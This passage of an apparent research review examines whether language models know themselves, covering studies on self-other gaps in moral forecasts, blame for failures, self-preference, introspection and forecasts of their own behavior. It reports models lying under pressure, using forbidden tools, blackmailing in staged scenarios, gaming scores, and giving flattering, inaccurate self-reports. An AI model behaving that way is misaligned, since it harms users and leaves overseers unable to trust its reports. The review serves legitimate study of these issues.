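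Nobody asked the models how altruistic people or other assistants are, so the experiment might show a level error, but it can't show a self-other gap. A model that overrated every assistant equally would have produced the same result. Blandfort and Pawar did include a question about a generic agent, and found that asking about "you" instead made the answers more flattering.

### Reporting a friend

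*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models read about someone who had witnessed a crime. The crimes ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating someone badly enough to need hospital care, and the culprit was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers then asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. Combining the crimes, relationships and questions gave 1,296 prompts.

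On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time both when asked what is right and when asked what "you" do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. All three kinds of answer shifted toward silence as the relationship between the witness and the culprit got closer, but the answers about people shifted much more, and the models mentioned loyalty more often when explaining them.

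This looks a lot like situational neglect. In the jigsaw study, students expected a group to affect others but not themselves. The models similarly predicted that friendship and family would sway people, while the choices they stated for themselves stayed close to what they called right. But answers that are nearly all "yes" have less room to vary, so a ceiling effect could explain some of the difference.

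But the resemblance may be superficial, because a model has no parents or siblings. The culprit is also described as *the witness's* best friend, while the person deciding whether to report it is *you*. A model that took this literally would have no reason to be loyal. The students had no such excuse, since they came from the same population as the people who ignored the spilled jigsaw. A closer parallel would make the culprit someone the model had its own tie to, such as a user it had been helping all day.

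The figure of about 50% is the share of prompts to which the models answered "yes", not a forecast that half of people would report the crime. A model that estimated that 40% of people would report each crime could answer "no" every time and score zero, while an estimate of 60% could lead to a score of 100%. The difference between the "you" and "people" scores is therefore a poor measure of the size of any self-other gap.

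No actual rate of reporting exists for either side. Four members of the research team judged 80 of the cases, but they judged whether someone *should* report the crime, which is a poor check on a prediction of what people do. The researchers also didn't put any model in a position to report a crime. A model might predict that it would report a crime, then do nothing when it comes across one during a long task.

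The researchers also tested four post-trained OLMo models. In one, the "yes" rate was lower for the model itself than for people (60% against 75%), so the comparison doesn't favor the model in every case. In two others, the rate for "you" was more than 40 points higher than for people, but well below the rate for what is right (61% against 77%, and 53% against 84%). This suggests that those two models didn't simply repeat the moral answer when the question was about themselves.

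### Who gets the blame for a failure

People seem to show the actor-observer asymmetry when explaining failures, blaming circumstances for their own and character for other people's. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps.

The study used 200 records of failures with no clear culprit. In one, an agent asked another to "clean up" some code, and the second deleted functions that looked unused. The request was vague, but the second agent could have asked for clarification. Half the records involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents. Each model judged every record twice, once with a prompt saying it had done the work itself and once with a prompt saying it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, it had to blame either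 the agent that did the work or something external, such as the request.

A model shows the human-like pattern if it blames something external when it is the actor but blames the agent when it is the reviewer. This pattern appeared in 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record, and the reverse appeared in 1% to 10%. The table shows how often each model blamed the agent in each role, based on the published counts.

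| Model | User and agent: as actor | User and agent: as reviewer | Two agents: as actor | Two agents: as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model blamed the agent more often as a reviewer than as the actor. Only GPT-5.1's difference in the records with a user could easily be due to chance, since the model showed the human-like pattern five times and the reverse once.

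GPT-5.1 also showed the effect, though. When a user was involved, it blamed the agent 94% of the time in both roles, which left little room for a difference between them. When the alternative was to blame another agent's instructions, its answers shifted by 20 points. Models may have learned to take the blame when a user is unhappy. That would fit the reward route, whereas the asymmetry itself could come from imitating how people explain their failures.

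Being assigned the actor's role in a prompt is a weak version of being the actor. GPT-5.1 wrote all the failures, so no tested model had done the work or had any internal record of doing it. The prompts also changed both whose work it was and whether the model was the reviewer. People expect reviewers to find fault, so the reviewer role could make a model harsher regardless of whose work it was. A prompt that made the model review its own work would separate the two effects.

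Li and colleagues also used question-answering tasks where the cause of a failure was known. If the system had retrieved the necessary evidence and the answer was still wrong, the answering agent was at fault. In these tasks, they explicitly prompted models to be a defensive executor or a critical observer. For Qwen3-30B on database questions, switching the role changed the verdict in 25% of cases, but less than half of those changes (10.4% of all cases) went in the human-like direction, so telling the model to be defensive didn't reliably produce excuses.

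They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to argue for and against one explanation, then settle on a verdict that fits the evidence. On financial questions, the human-like pattern fell from 22.7% of cases to 5.4%. Training can evidently remove much of this role effect, whatever its origin.

Agents can also seem to excuse themselves when they aren't doing so. In the experiments in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents passed material along a chain in which the researchers had planted a defect. When the chain was divided among three companies, GPT agents correctly traced 44% of defects that began in another company but only 13% of those that began in their own. This gap reflects where the defect entered the chain rather than agents protecting their company. An agent near where the defect began saw it arrive in its incoming material and blamed the sender. Even when one company owned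 the whole chain, accuracy ranged from 5% to 98% depending on where the defect entered. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same with one company as with three.

Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this flaw, because the model had the same record in both roles. But the flaw shows how easily a difference in evidence can be mistaken for a motive, as in Moore and Small's work on people.

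### Motives for blowing the whistle

If models learned from text the kind of cynicism people showed about lying in the die games, they should be suspicious of other people's motives too.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with 867 people in two samples. Each respondent read about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The physician either keeps quiet or tells someone. Respondents rated his character and how much he acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm.

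The models roughly matched people on the physician's character, but not on his motives. Across all versions, they rated his concern for others an average of 1.13 points higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his wish to harm 1.07 points lower. In the smaller sample, people saw no more concern for others in a physician who reported the fraud than in one who kept quiet, but all five models rated the one who reported it as more concerned, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

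In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), four newer Claude models and Gemma 4 12B also credited the whistleblower with more concern for others and less malice than people did. A model might detect a possible wish to harm and leave it out of the answer, or it might not detect one at all. Ratings alone can't distinguish these two explanations, so Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity.

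They used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a network's activity how strongly a concept is present. To train the probes, they wrote short accounts of 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They then applied the probes to Gemma just before it rated the physician. They took its stated rating at the same point, as the average of the digits 1 to 6 weighted by the probability Gemma gave each one.

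The probe's reading and the rating have different units, so Wu and Shi put them on a common scale, where 1 is Gemma's value for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is its value for texts that state an opposite motive. The table gives the results for a physician who told the clinic's compliance office.

| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating | Stated minus internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 |
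| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

For the two selfish motives, the differences between Gemma's ratings and its internal readings were small enough to be chance. The probes found very little suspicion of these motives, so Gemma doesn't seem to have left any out of its ratings. For the two kind motives, its ratings were well above its internal readings. It even rated the physician as more motivated by duty than people in texts that said they acted from duty.

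The probes detected malice when the story said the physician wanted to harm his colleague, with the internal reading rising to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for a grudge raised both the reading and the rating. Pushing Gemma's activity toward the wish to harm brought its ratings of that motive up to the human level, so the probed direction affects the answers. But the push also raised its ratings of self-interest, which suggests that the direction partly represents bad motives in general.

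In a similar story about an insurance company, 201 people explained an employee's actions in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3%, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% when the story included a grudge.

The models were less suspicious than people of the same man in the same story, which is evidence against the idea that models simply absorb human cynicism. If models were also more charitable when forecasting behavior, they would predict better behavior from their peers, and the self-other gap would narrow.

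Copying could still explain the results if people write about whistleblowers more admiringly than they rate them in an anonymous survey. The models also answered as simulated people with an assigned age and gender, so they weren't necessarily giving an assistant's own view. The internal readings come from only one model, with 12 billion parameters, and the corresponding base model used too little of the rating scale for a useful comparison.

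Gemma was not charitable to everyone. It rated a physician who kept quiet lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. It seems to have exaggerated the moral difference between speaking up and staying silent, which one would expect from a model that has learned approved answers more than from one that rates everyone generously.

### Preferring an assigned identity

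A model that tends to favor whatever it treats as itself will behave as if it wished to think well of itself, even if it has no such wish. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found this tendency in 72 experiments with eight models. In the main task, a model read a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "hate", and wrote one of two AI names next to each. An answer counted as favoring GPT if it put GPT next to a good word or the other name next to a bad one.

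On ChatGPT's public website, 90% of GPT-4o's answers favored GPT over Claude. The preference disappeared in the programming interface, where the model was given no information about its identity. One line of text was then enough to assign it an identity.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Answers favoring GPT over Claude | Answers favoring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 51% | 53% |
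| It was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| It was the rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference therefore followed the name the model had just been given. Models even favored "Kingo", an AI system that Lehr and colleagues had invented, after being told they were Kingo, so the preference could not have come from a judgment about which product is better. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which split its answers about evenly when told it was GPT.

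The assigned identity also affected more practical judgments. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. As Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Models favored the candidate or product that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than a quarter of a point.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect. That argument is fairly weak, since a model could be playing the role of ChatGPT and also be bad at following instructions to be neutral. A better argument is that the models linked words like "me" and "myself" with good words even when nobody had given them a name.

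An association between "me" and "good" could have some of the same effects in a model that self-enhancement has in people. A model could learn it through imitation or reward. But the experiments don't show whether the association responds to a threat, as self-enhancement did in Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman's students, because nobody compared models that had just failed with models that had just succeeded. Linking a name with "love" also doesn't mean that a model will overestimate how honestly it will behave.

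Researchers have also tested whether models acting as judges prefer their own answers, and much of the early evidence has not held up. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes wrongly choose its own, but it may make the same mistake with an equally poor answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in reproductions of four earlier studies. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten newer models gave their own work significantly higher scores and two gave it significantly lower ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

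Some self-preference survives careful controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with how a panel of other models ranked the same answer. Judges favored their own answers even without knowing who had written what, and model names changed the size of the bias by only about 8%. This is nearly the opposite of Lehr and colleagues' finding that the bias depended entirely on the name. The medical judges may have favored the kind of answer they tend to write.

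### Pride in last place

If models had a strong counterpart to human self-enhancement, we might expect them to choose self-esteem as a quality to increase. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve in them. He presented every pair from a set of 32 qualities, taken from psychological questionnaires, in both orders.

Honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average, and caring toward the people the model works with won 80%. The eight qualities related to self-esteem won about 26% on average, and pride came last with 9.7%. The exact ranking is uncertain for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, which reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the two options swapped places. Averaging over both orders keeps this from favoring either option.

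Some models wanted more self-regard for another assistant than for themselves. When the question was about an update to "an AI assistant" instead of "you", pride rose from 18% to 37% for Claude Sonnet 5, and satisfaction with what it is rose from 8% to 42% for Gemma 4 31B. A person who wanted less pride for herself than for a colleague would seem modest, which is not what self-enhancement predicts.

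But a model's ranking of the traits it would improve doesn't show how highly it already rates itself. A person may rank pride last because she thinks she has plenty, or rank honesty first because she thinks she lacks it or wants to be seen valuing it. People also tend to think less of anyone who claims to be above average, so training on human approval would likely teach an assistant to avoid claiming pride, even if it had also learned to overstate how well it would behave.

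## Whether language models know more about themselves than an observer does

In Dunning's voting study, informed peers' predictions tracked whether students voted almost as closely as the students' own predictions did, so the students' predictions alone could not show that they knew themselves better than others did. A language model's descriptions of itself also need to be compared with an informed observer's. An assistant that says it sometimes states false things with confidence is probably right, but the same is true of nearly every other assistant, and it could have learned this from text about them.

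### What counts as self-access

A model shows self-access only if it predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider can:

self-advantage = accuracy of the model about itself − accuracy of the outsider about the model

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example of a report that fails this test, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

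Song, Lederman and colleagues applied this standard to a model's *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Earlier researchers had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four models for either a factual sentence or a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. When the setting was clearly high or low, the models' reports were no more accurate than chance, or than other models' judgments of the same kind of sentence.

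For predictions of behavior, the outside observer can be a second model with the same information. A researcher can also ask the same model what a generic agent would do, which removes the reference to itself but leaves its general knowledge and skill unchanged.

### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar used both kinds of outsider. Their twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning switched off and once with a little reasoning.

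Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias in decisions such as loan approvals, accuracy on exam questions, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, picking a wrong answer that earns more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, and blackmail or similar acts in staged scenarios. The other two measured how often the model, working as an airline's customer service agent, broke the airline's rules and how often it handed the customer to a human.

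Each evaluation had several conditions, such as the subjects of the exam questions, and the researchers measured how often the model acted a certain way in each. They then correlated the model's forecasts with those rates. This measures ranking accuracy across situations instead of people. A model scores well if, for example, it gives way to users more often on law questions than on chemistry questions and forecasts this difference. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores zero.

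| Information behind the forecast | Whose behavior the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's results in other conditions | The model itself | .19 |
| The same results, given to another model | The model under test | .28 |
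| The exact test items | The model itself | .24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody was asked | .53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself rather than about a generic agent didn't. When the test items were shown, the difference between the two questions was small enough to be chance. The plain self-report did worse than the generic version, partly because many models answered "never" for every condition and so didn't rank the conditions at all.

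The figure of .35 for other models' answers overstates how well they did individually, because it comes from averaging several models' forecasts, which cancels some of their separate mistakes. A fairer comparison scores each model's own forecasts against every model's behavior. Those forecasts correlated at .27 with the behavior of the model that made them and at .25 with the behavior of other models, a difference of only .02.

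The development data support this. When six models forecast one another's exam results by name, the other five all predicted Llama 3.3's results better than it did. In another check, the six models read their own and one another's past results and forecast about equally well from either (.24 from their own, .25 from the others'), so they showed no special ability to interpret their own records.

The models differed widely in when they broke the airline's rules, and forecasts of that behavior were still poor. These results would mean little if the models had all behaved alike. The airline evaluation has a different weakness. The models saw only the start of each session, so they may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast, even for someone who knows the speaker well.

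Blandfort and Pawar removed the variation that other models' measured behavior could predict, and found that self-predictions made with the test items in view still had a correlation of .12 with what was left. These self-predictions therefore explained between 1% and 2% of the remaining variation. The correlation came mainly from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving way to users. It may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model that read the items more carefully than the other models did on average would also produce it. Plain self-reports added no detectable signal.

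The frontier models were not clearly better at this than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlations for their plain self-reports were .02 higher, with a margin of error from −.12 to +.17, so they could still be modestly better.

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before they scored the final test data. Nine held as stated, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures counts against self-access, because the larger self-advantage seen on two of the evaluations in the development data disappeared in the test data.

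### How naming the self changes the answer

Asking about "you" did change how high the forecasts were. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models could see the test items, the difference was 9 points. Asking about "you" raised the forecast for exam accuracy, where a high rate is good. It made no difference on the measure of demographic bias, where neither a higher nor a lower score was more flattering.

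This experiment measures the same three quantities as the human design, so each error can be calculated separately. The figures are for the plain description, and negative numbers mean the forecasts were too low.

| Behavior | Error about self | Error about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to a user who is wrong | −8 points | +5 points |
| Picking a wrong answer for more points | −2 points | +31 points |
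| Breaking an airline's rules | −12 points | −5 points |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 points | −35 points |
| Lying under pressure | −34 points | −19 points |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 points | −17 points |

Averaged over the six behaviors, models underestimated their own misbehavior by 22 points and that of AI agents in general by 7. The daffodil study found the same pattern in people. Their predictions were too favorable for both themselves and others, and the error was about three times as large for themselves.

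The average of 7 points understates the error in the generic forecasts, though, because errors of +31 and −35 partly cancel. Ignoring direction, generic forecasts were off by about 19 points and self-predictions by about 22. Across all nine evaluations and the individual conditions, self-predictions were even slightly more accurate (25 points off, against 27). Asking about a generic agent removed much of the bias but did not make forecasts of the rate more accurate. When the behavior was picking wrong answers to earn points, the flattering forecast was also nearly correct.

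Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two questions after they had seen the test results, and they call it descriptive. Their earlier prediction that self-reports would be too low overall held.

When asked what "you" would do, models also tended to state a policy ("I would not") and forecast exactly zero, whereas they estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the development data, 27% of pairs of answers to the same item combined a zero for the self with a higher number for the generic agent, and only 3% were the other way round. Similarly, a student who says she will buy a daffodil because she means to is answering a question about frequency with an intention.

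In one respect, this resembles base-rate neglect with some self-flattery. The model has a general picture of how AI agents behave, and asking about itself moves its forecast away from that picture in its own favor. But the students knew roughly how many of their peers would buy a flower, whereas the models' general picture was poor. It correlated with a model's behavior at .28 at best, about half the correlation for other models' measured behavior. The models didn't have those measurements, and they also have to choose a reference class.

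People's self-predictions also contain private information. Subtracting a fixed amount from the students' voting forecasts would have corrected their overall level and left a useful ranking. The models' self-predictions ranked situations no better than their generic predictions did, so a similar correction would reveal almost nothing specific to each model.

The flattery doesn't require a wish to look good. In development tests, Blandfort and Pawar gave models a fuller description of how each behavior would be measured. A small Gemini model had forecast that it would pick the wrong answer for more points 75% of the time, but its forecast fell to 0% once the description made clear that the test counted this. This is what we would expect if training rewarded approved answers, since the extra detail made the approved answer more obvious.

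### Predicting the next answer

The best evidence that models can have some access to themselves comes from much smaller questions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a single hypothetical response, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

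Without extra training, models predicted their own behavior poorly. The researchers therefore trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same examples. Both then predicted the first model's answers on new kinds of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Greater ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

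Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model predicts its behavior by running part of the computation that would produce the answer, then reading off the property it was asked about.

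That explanation also fits the failures. Models couldn't predict the length of a long response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, all of which depend on text that would take many steps to write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints or doubts would change their answer, one of the questions in the study most like asking a student whether she will stick to her principles. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

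Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the advantage may come from similarity, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Someone who predicted her identical twin's tastes from her own would also do better than a stranger, without any access to the twin's mind. If GPT-4o and Llama tend to make different associations, that alone might make each model's answers harder for the other to learn.

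One study tested whether language models have special knowledge of themselves, using 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probability a model gives to a sentence directly measures its preference. The study also asked each model which sentence was better, and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than those of similar models. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, but they matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. In the grammar task, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25.

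This weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had already found that untrained models do this badly. A near-twin is also a very demanding control, because if two models have almost the same preferences, even a model with perfect access to its own would give answers that fit the other almost as well.

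Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would change their answers, but a model trained on the other's record predicted the other's answers just as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so their being less similar to the model could also explain this advantage.

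### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with 30,000 examples and then ran their own tests on the trained models. The middle column shows accuracy on single responses, and the last column shows how well plain self-reports ranked situations.

| Model | Predicting one response, before and after | Ranking situations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 |
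| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 |

Learning to predict the next response taught the models almost nothing about their habits. The researchers also trained a model on its habits directly, by showing it sets of related questions and training it to state how often it answered "yes" to questions like those. The model got much better at these predictions, but the improvement didn't spread consistently to other evaluations.

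Another problem with this training is that it changes the behavior the model is learning to describe. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated at .95 with its behavior before training and at .85 with its behavior afterwards, so it was partly describing its old behavior. A second round of training on the new behavior could change it again. Gemma's behavior changed little, and its predictions matched the old and new behavior about equally well. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, also partly described its old behavior, but their published correlations (.74 with the old behavior and .93 with the new) suggest that it described the new behavior better.

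Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After the training on habits, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by .41, but forecasts from other models' behavior also improved by .12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining .29 could come from Gemma's knowledge of itself.

### Detecting a current state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, studies whether models can access their own present state. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported an injection before writing anything related to the concept, so they can't have inferred those injections from their own words.

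Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking people about their intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as though the model had written it. When he asked about the word afterwards, the model normally called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own choice. The text before the model's answer was identical in both cases, so an outsider who read only that text could not have told them apart.

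Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed to show these abilities. The abilities also depend heavily on how the model is asked. *Latent Introspection* (2026) varied the instructions given to an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the model's detection rate ranged from 0.3% to 39.9%.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* disputes what the models are detecting. It added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model toward a concept, without anyone altering the model's activity directly. Four open models often reported these as injections too, so they may detect that something is odd without distinguishing where it came from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reviews related experiments and likewise notes that models can detect an injection and then make up what it was. A system can detect something in this sense without representing the fact that it is detecting it, as a smoke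 alarm does with smoke.

Even if the mechanism is shallow, the models have some access that an outside observer lacks, because someone who saw only the prompt and the output could not detect the injection. The dispute is over whether that access amounts to monitoring their own thoughts.

### Self-ratings that follow retraining

Some models describe themselves differently after training changes their behavior, without being told about the change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

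| Version | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0 on each. Across the 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. These self-reports were far better than those in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but the task was much easier. The models had to say whether they were broadly harmful after training that had changed them drastically, rather than which situations would make an ordinary assistant misbehave.

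The models retrained on correct trivia answers rated themselves as much milder than they acted. The size of that gap is uncertain because the two scores measure different things. The harmfulness score comes from the worst of ten responses to provocative prompts, whereas the self-rating averages answers to several kinds of question about the model's character.

Vaugrante and colleagues didn't ask an outsider to make the same judgment, or ask the models about AI assistants in general. A model trained to act like a villain may describe itself as a villain because villains in its training text describe themselves that way. It might also rate every other AI as harmful. Song and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier work on insecure code, arguing that models may have read text that links such code with descriptions of dangerous programs.

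*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes research in which narrow training acted much like adding one constant pattern to a model's activity. That single change could alter both how the model acts and how it describes itself, without the model inspecting its own behavior. The effect weakens when the trained behavior appears only after a particular trigger.

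A stricter experiment trains models on preferences that an outsider couldn't guess from general knowledge of AI. In work by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses, models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features and could then report those weights accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, and the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but reported preferences that tended to be the opposite of the ones they acted on. Evidently, a model can learn to act on preferences without learning to report them accurately.

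### Ranking 25 models against one another

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model knows which situations change its behavior. Psychologists more often ask whether a person knows how she compares with other people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked whether models from 17 developers know how they compare with other models.

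Earlier comparisons used human personality questionnaires, which may fit models badly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to each model 30 times. He then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models. Three AI judges rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

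The models' self-ratings were very consistent from one run to the next but almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of their behavior. The correlation averaged .09, with a range of uncertainty from −.07 to .18. People and AI judges agreed with each other at .51, so the models differed in ways that others could see.

| Trait | Self-rating and human rating | Human rating and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
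| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

Self-reports did best on verbosity, though with only 25 models, even a correlation of .40 is compatible with no relationship. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably more words (r = .12). Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because observers agreed about it most. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

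In Vazire's model of human self-knowledge, people judge themselves worst on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable. Contreras suggests something similar for assistants, which developers may train more strongly to present themselves as careful than as brief. The study doesn't test self-access directly, since nobody else had to predict the models' behavior in advance. But the models' self-ratings were so uninformative that there is little accuracy for self-access to explain.

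Models' self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. A developer who used only AI judges could mistakenly conclude that self-ratings worked well for this trait.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also studied 25 models and compared the values they claimed with the advice they gave in more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas. Models often said that people should think before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option.

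### Why access to a state doesn't reveal a habit

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) distinguishes between reporting a current internal state and reporting a trait learned in training. The experiments fit this distinction. A model that detects an injected concept uses activity present while it answers. A model that predicts the second character of its next response may be able to produce most of that response internally. But how often a model gives way to users is a pattern across many responses.

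Blandfort and Pawar propose that such a rate exists only in the model's weights, as a procedure for responding to each input. The weights might determine, for example, that the model gives way in 30% of conversations about chemistry, but the model never has to calculate that number. Training can attach a number to a type of question, as someone might memorize a statistic about herself. That would explain why the models' improvements stayed so narrow.

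Even if a model could simulate one of its conversations exactly, that simulation would be a poor guide to how often it behaves a certain way. Suppose a model gives way in 30% of chemistry conversations and simulates one of them. It either gives way in the simulation or doesn't, so it would forecast a rate of 100% or 0%, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An outsider who knows only how assistants usually behave and guesses 40% has a squared error of 0.01. Averaging independent simulations divides the model's average squared error by the number of simulations, so the model would need more than 21 of them to have a smaller error than the outsider.

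If the model simulated only its most likely response, it would forecast 0% for anything it does less than half the time. This, rather than flattery, could explain some of the flat denials. It can't easily explain them all, because models also predicted almost no misconduct in the blackmail evaluation, where some actual rates reached 85%.

People's self-knowledge is similarly uneven, as Vazire found when she compared anxiety with talkativeness. Unlike people, who can remember what they did last week, a model normally can't consult its past conversations. Giving it those records would improve its forecasts of its own behavior, but they would improve another model's forecasts of it at least as much.

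Blandfort and Pawar suggest several ways to test their explanation, which is still a hypothesis. The most direct is to train a linear probe on an open model's internal activity while it answers questions, and see whether the probe can recover the model's own rates. Their account predicts that it can't, in which case asking better questions won't help. If the probe does recover the rates, the model has the information but doesn't report it.
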